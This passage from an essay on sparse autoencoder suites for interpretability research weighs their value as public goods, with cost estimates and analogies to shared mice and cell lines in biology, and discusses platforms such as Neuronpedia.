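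Another problem is that models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly. This happens rarely during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and learns from their scores, so the model gets few chances to learn to avoid it. The team first tried steering the model towards better answers, but this didn't produce correct reasoning and made the text less fluent. It then steered one answer in each group towards repetition, as a bad example for the model to avoid, where clumsy text does no harm. In three models, repetition fell faster and much further than with ordinary reinforcement learning. It would be useful to know how well a script that just copied a sentence over and over would have done, since that would be a much simpler way to produce bad examples.

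The Qwen Team had paid for its suite and had an interest in showing that it was useful, so a sunk-cost explanation is possible here too. But the sunk cost would be the team's own recent spending, and the team had decided to build the suite when the failures of Gemma Scope's SAEs were already public.

### Which uses needed a public suite

| Use | Published | SAEs or transcoders | What the researchers compared it with |
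|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses from text (Movva and colleagues) | February 2025 | Their own, trained in minutes | Three other methods, which found about half as many |
| Tracing a model's reasoning (Anthropic) | March 2025 | Private | Predictions tested by intervening on the model |
| Checking datasets (Smith and colleagues) | March 2025 | Gemma Scope | A probe-based check by another team, which did about as well |
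| Explaining emergent misalignment (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*) | June 2025 | Private | The effects of steering with the latent |
| Comparing and searching texts (Jiang and colleagues) | December 2025 | Goodfire's public SAE | Language models and ordinary embeddings, which mostly did worse |
| Developing models (*Qwen-Scope*) | Spring 2026 | A new suite of its own | Other training methods and unguided data, but no probes or prompts |

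The public suites can't be the reason for most of these uses. Movva and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI didn't use them, and the Qwen Team built its own. Smith and colleagues used a public suite, but their team had made it and could have used it without releasing it. Only Jiang and colleagues, among the groups in the table, found a new use for an SAE that somebody else had trained and released.

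The dates also count against the idea that researchers invented new uses to rescue a failing method. The work on hypothesis generation came out before Google DeepMind's announcement, and Anthropic's study came out in the same month, so the work behind it must have started earlier. Peng and colleagues argued only afterwards that these uses belonged together and were what SAEs were good for. In that sense, the setbacks changed how people described the method more than what they were already doing with it.

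The table is biased towards famous results, though, and companies that can train their own SAEs produce many of those. Public weights probably matter more for the many smaller papers that come later. The AI text detector takes its approach from Movva and colleagues and its weights from Gemma Scope. The addition problem on Google DeepMind's list for Gemma Scope 2 likewise follows up Anthropic's study. In both cases, the idea came from people who had trained their own SAEs or transcoders, and free weights let others follow it up without doing the same. One could measure how much the suites add by counting the follow-up studies of each new use on equally popular open models with and without a suite.

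## What the shared tools are worth as public goods

A suite that led to few new uses could still have been worth building if it saved researchers work, let more people take part or made results easier to compare. Published weights can do this at low cost because they are close to what economists call a public good, something anyone can use without leaving less for others. Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the weights if they credit the source. The weights are not a pure public good, mainly because users also need Gemma 2, which has a separate licence, and a computer that can run it.

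Hosted computing is different because a GPU serving one visitor has less time for others. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) limited each user of that method on Neuronpedia to 120 requests an hour by default. They also asked people not to fetch SAE latents one at a time from the site's servers, since anyone can download them in bulk. In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) wrote that faster software would let the platform raise its limits and host larger models, but some limit will always remain.

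Public goods tend to be underfunded because each user would rather somebody else paid. Suppose a tool suite costs $300,000 and is worth $5,000 to each of 200 teams. The teams would gain $1 million in total, but no single team would pay for the suite. *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2010) describes the same problem in biology, where a scientist who checks and shares a cell line gets only a small part of the benefit. Governments pay for most national collections of such materials, while commercial collections stock a narrow range that is cheap to store and likely to sell soon.

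The large SAE suites partly escaped the underfunding common to public goods because companies had their own reasons to pay for them. But Google built suites for its own Gemma models and Alibaba built one for its own Qwen models, so the supply depends on which companies want their models studied. A company seeking publicity could even build more than researchers need. Since the suites are free, download counts don't show how much they are worth to users.

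### What a suite saves

To estimate how much repeated training a suite avoids, let $N$ be the number of projects that use a suite and $p$ the share that would otherwise have trained their own SAEs. If each of those projects needs $k$ SAEs at a cost of $c$ each, plus $w$ in working time, the total saving is

$$B = N \times p \times (kc + w)$$

Lieberum and colleagues' example of eight chips working for about a day comes to 195 chip-hours per SAE. At an assumed $1.50 per chip-hour, that is about $300. If a project needs ten SAEs and two weeks of work at $2,000 a week, it saves $7,000. The number of projects is also an assumption, since nobody has published a count. With 200 projects, the saving depends on $p$ as follows:

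| Share that would have trained their own SAEs | Total saving |
|---|---|
| 100% | $1,400,000 |
| 50% | $700,000 |
| 20% | $280,000 |
| 5% | $70,000 |

If Gemma Scope cost $300,000 to train, a figure within Potts's range, the savings from avoided training cover that cost only if at least 21% of its users would otherwise have trained their own SAEs. Many of them might have been content with an SAE that takes 13 minutes to train and costs almost nothing in computing. In that case they save only the $4,000 of working time, and the required share rises to about 38%.

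Many people use SAEs only because they can download them, so the share who would otherwise have trained their own is probably low. The estimate of savings from avoided training also leaves out the builders' wages, so those savings alone are a weak justification for a large suite.

### Access and a common reference

People who would not have trained their own sparse autoencoders save no training costs when a suite is shared, but they may gain the most from it. Lieberum and colleagues said they released their suite partly because the cost of training one was limiting research outside industry. The gain is the value of what someone does with the suite minus the value of what they would have done instead. A student who wants to trace a computation through every layer of a 9-billion-parameter model might otherwise have to use a much smaller model or change topics. A student who wants to detect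 harmful requests could use a linear probe instead, and the gain is negative if the probe works better.

A suite also gives researchers a common reference, which is what He and colleagues meant by a "common language". The benefit grows faster than the number of users. If ten teams study the same latents, 45 pairs of teams can check each other's findings directly, but if the teams split evenly between two suites, only 20 pairs can.

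A few carefully documented SAEs for one popular model could provide much of this benefit, though, because it depends on everyone using the same SAEs, not on having thousands of them. Part of it also has to be rebuilt for each new model, because a latent in Gemma Scope has no exact counterpart in Gemma Scope 2.

### Evidence from mice

Nobody seems to have measured these benefits for SAEs, but economists have studied what happened when biologists got easier access to shared materials. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on Cre-lox and Onco, two methods of engineering mice for medical research. Its licence required academics to report their progress every year, restricted informal sharing of mice and entitled DuPont to revenue from any commercial product. In 1998 and 1999 DuPont made agreements with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that removed these conditions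 for academics. Academics then only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) used the agreements as a natural experiment in *Of Mice and Academics*. They collected 2,171 papers that each introduced a new kind of mouse. The agreements covered the mice in 130 of these papers, and the other 2,041 papers served as a comparison group. They then compared how citations to the two groups changed. Suppose yearly citations to a typical comparison paper fall from 10 to 9, while those to a paper covered by the agreements rise from 10 to 12. Without the agreements, we would have expected the covered paper to fall to 9 as well, so the estimated effect is an increase of a third.

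The actual estimate was 30%, and it grew from 22% in the early years to 43% later. It was larger for Cre-lox mice (47%) than for Onco mice (27%), which many researchers could already get from a non-profit laboratory. Much of the increase came from people and topics that were new to a particular mouse:

| What the team counted | New to that mouse | Already linked to that mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | +38% | +13%, not significant |
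| Institutions | +27% | +13%, weakly significant |
| Journals | +38% | +20% |
| Keywords | +26% | −7.5%, not significant |

This fits the idea that an upfront cost mostly discourages newcomers with untested ideas. Openness also didn't stop people from making new tools. *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), the published version by Murray, Aghion and colleagues, found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice.

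But Murray and colleagues counted a keyword as new if it was new to that mouse, even if biologists had used it for years with other mice. Some of the increase may have come from researchers switching from one mouse to another. The measure also can't distinguish a good new use from a poor one. Applied to Gemma Scope, it would count every new use as greater diversity, even if a simpler method would have worked better.

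### Evidence from cell lines

Furman and Stern studied biological resource centres, which store materials such as cell lines, confirm their identity, and send them to researchers. Between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, three collections moved to the largest centre, the American Type Culture Collection. Two moved because their institutes were short of money, and the third because the scientist in charge changed jobs. These reasons were unrelated to how useful the cells were, so the moves make a reasonable natural experiment.

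The economists matched 108 papers about the cells with 108 other papers, mostly on similar subjects in the same journals. Papers whose cells moved already had more citations, but the economists allowed for this and found that the move increased citations by 57% to 135%, depending on the method. The effect grew from about 40% soon after the move to over 125% ten years later. MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports that the increase was 70% for papers in leading journals and 116% for papers in lesser-known ones, where researchers may have had less confidence in the original result. It also reports the economists' rough calculation that resource centres reduce the cost per citation by a factor of ten.

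Researchers could get these cells before the move, so the study measures the effect of storing them in a better place, not of free access. Its results are therefore more relevant to what a platform like Neuronpedia might add to a suite than to the release of the weights.

### How far the comparison holds

Biological materials can stay useful for decades. In the late 1960s scientists found a heat-loving microbe in a Yellowstone hot spring and deposited it in the same collection, though it had no obvious practical use. More than 15 years later it became essential to the polymerase chain reaction, now a standard way to copy DNA. A suite of SAEs is less likely to become useful so late, because researchers keep moving to newer models.

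Biologists also had much worse alternatives than AI researchers have. Making a new engineered mouse took at least 18 months, whereas someone with labelled examples can train a linear probe very quickly. Without free access, many biologists would therefore have faced a long delay or given up the project, but an AI researcher may only have to use a simpler method.

The biggest difference between engineered mice and SAEs is that biologists broadly agreed the mice were useful. A laboratory can check whether a mouse lacks a certain gene, but a latent's label is often only a guess. Korznikov and colleagues also found that partly random SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tests.

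A hidden flaw in a shared research material can affect everyone who uses it. Walter Nelson-Rees and collaborators showed that a vigorous cell line called HeLa had contaminated dozens of other lines widely used in the 1970s, which cast doubt on decades of cancer research. Researchers could still cite studies of the contaminated cells. Resource centres reduce this risk by testing the cell lines they distribute. Nobody certifies that Gemma Scope's latents mean what their labels suggest, although anyone can confirm that they have an exact copy.

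The two studies are therefore good evidence that easier access increases use and attracts newcomers, but they don't show whether it was good for more people to use SAEs.

### When a suite does net harm

Let $S$ be the savings from avoided training, $A$ the gains from wider access and $R$ the value of a common reference. Let $D$ be the loss from researchers who would have used a better method, and $C$ the costs still to come. A suite does net harm if

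$$D + C > S + A + R$$

The cost of training counts toward $C$ only until someone builds the suite. If $D$ is larger than the benefits, the suite would do net harm even if it cost nothing.

Suppose that 20 of the 200 projects would have trained their own SAEs, so the suite saves them $140,000 in total. Another 60 look for unknown concepts, and each is worth $10,000 more than what the researchers would have done otherwise, which adds $600,000. The remaining 120 would have used a better method without the suite. If the suite costs $300,000 to build and we leave out the value of the common reference, it does net harm when these 120 projects lose more than about $3,700 each. If the suite cost nothing to build and maintain, the limit would be about $6,200.

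An extra option can't hurt someone who chooses well and bears all the consequences. Any harm must therefore come from people who overestimate SAEs, or from choices that harm others, as in the streetlight experiment. But public weights also made it easier to find out where SAEs fail, which should reduce $D$ over time.

Nobody knows how large $D$ is. Furman and Stern tried to check for something similar by looking at citations to other papers by the scientists who had developed the cells. If researchers had merely switched from one material to another, these citations should have fallen, but they rose. The test was not very demanding, because most of the papers covered related research rather than true substitutes. For SAEs, one could check whether research on probes and steering vectors grew more slowly for Gemma 2 than for equally popular models without an SAE suite.

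### Funding platforms separately

Funding platforms separately from suites is one arrangement that could reduce $D$ without losing much of the benefit, because a platform could then drop a method without losing its income. Neuronpedia's general grants already do this to some extent.

The platform has also received money for work on one suite, Gemma Scope. Its team asked on Manifund for money to make 40 million pages and labels for the suite's latents. Nanda, whose team built Gemma Scope, had suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it. Austin Chen supported the grant but found the application "a bit sparse". Lin explained that the team had been unsure how much Google DeepMind would want it to reveal, and then added more detail.

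The labels were a public good too, and AxBench later depended on them. The grant was also easy to check because it paid only for computing and the task was clear. But a platform that relied on such grants would have reason to welcome every new suite of SAEs. A general grant would let its staff decide whether 40 million SAE labels were the best use of the money.

### Open formats

A platform is also less dependent on SAEs if its software works with other methods. In 2025, Lin used an imaginary "Sparse PuppyEncoder" to show how Neuronpedia's export tools could handle new kinds of SAE. The newer interp-engine is more general. It gives researchers 34 standard places to read a model's activations, and these places have the same names in models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. Linear probes and SAEs both need activations, so this software is useful for both.

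Lin also reports that the team compared the engine's results with other software's on more than 50 models, and found and helped fix errors in other engines. This is a little like the checking that resource centres do, but it covers only the activations, not the conclusions people draw from them.

Neuronpedia is not completely neutral, because it belongs to the same organisation as the SAE library SAELens. Still, people have probably tried open formats more fully than any other arrangement.

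### A fresh case for each suite

Builders could also justify each new suite by estimating how many projects need SAEs, how many could use probes, and whether a few layers would be enough, instead of pointing to the popularity of the last suite. Google DeepMind did some of this when it explained the demand for Gemma Scope 2, but did not publish a comparison with what the same researchers could have done without a suite.

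Funders can encourage this by paying for work on a problem rather than a method. The *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models. Teams proposing to use SAEs would have to compete with teams proposing other approaches. However, a call for new methods is poorly suited to maintaining existing tools, so platforms would still need separate funding.

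### Usage figures

Better usage figures would help make the case for a new suite, and biology again has a precedent for improving them. Piekniewska, Anderson and colleagues studied stock centres, which supply laboratories with organisms such as mice. The centres asked researchers to cite a standard identifier for each resource. At first, about half of citations used only a nickname. Within several years, about 85% used a form that made the resource easy to find. The study could not tell whether the requests or changes to the centres' websites were responsible.

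SAE builders could ask for something similar, with an identifier for the exact suite, layer and dictionary. Recording why each paper used the SAE would also help. A paper that audits Gemma Scope and one that uses it to solve a problem would both count as use, but only the second is a reason to build another suite for the same purpose. No SAE suite appears to have such a system yet.

### Rival methods side by side

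Neuronpedia has hosted rivals to SAEs, starting with the AxBench concepts. In November 2026, its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced that the site had added ICA Lens. This method finds directions that respond strongly to a few words or topics and weakly to most others, without training a large dictionary. *ICA Lens* suggests trying the method before more expensive tools such as large SAEs. A newcomer who sees both on the same site is more likely to try ICA Lens first.

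A competing method can also make an older one more useful. Lin and Chanin gave SAE latents to a Natural Language Autoencoder and found that it produced passable labels for some of them. The autoencoder costs less to run than the leading language models often used for labeling. They called the experiment "super unscientific" and asked someone to test it properly. If it works, it could make future SAE suites cheaper to label, but it would not improve SAEs on tasks where probes outperform them.

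Neuronpedia hosts several methods, but its menu has a page for SAE evaluations and none for comparing SAEs with probes or ICA Lens. AxBench did compare methods on the same concepts and models, but only for Gemma 2. Running a similar test on each new model, first with a few trial SAEs, would show whether a full suite was worth building before anyone paid for it.
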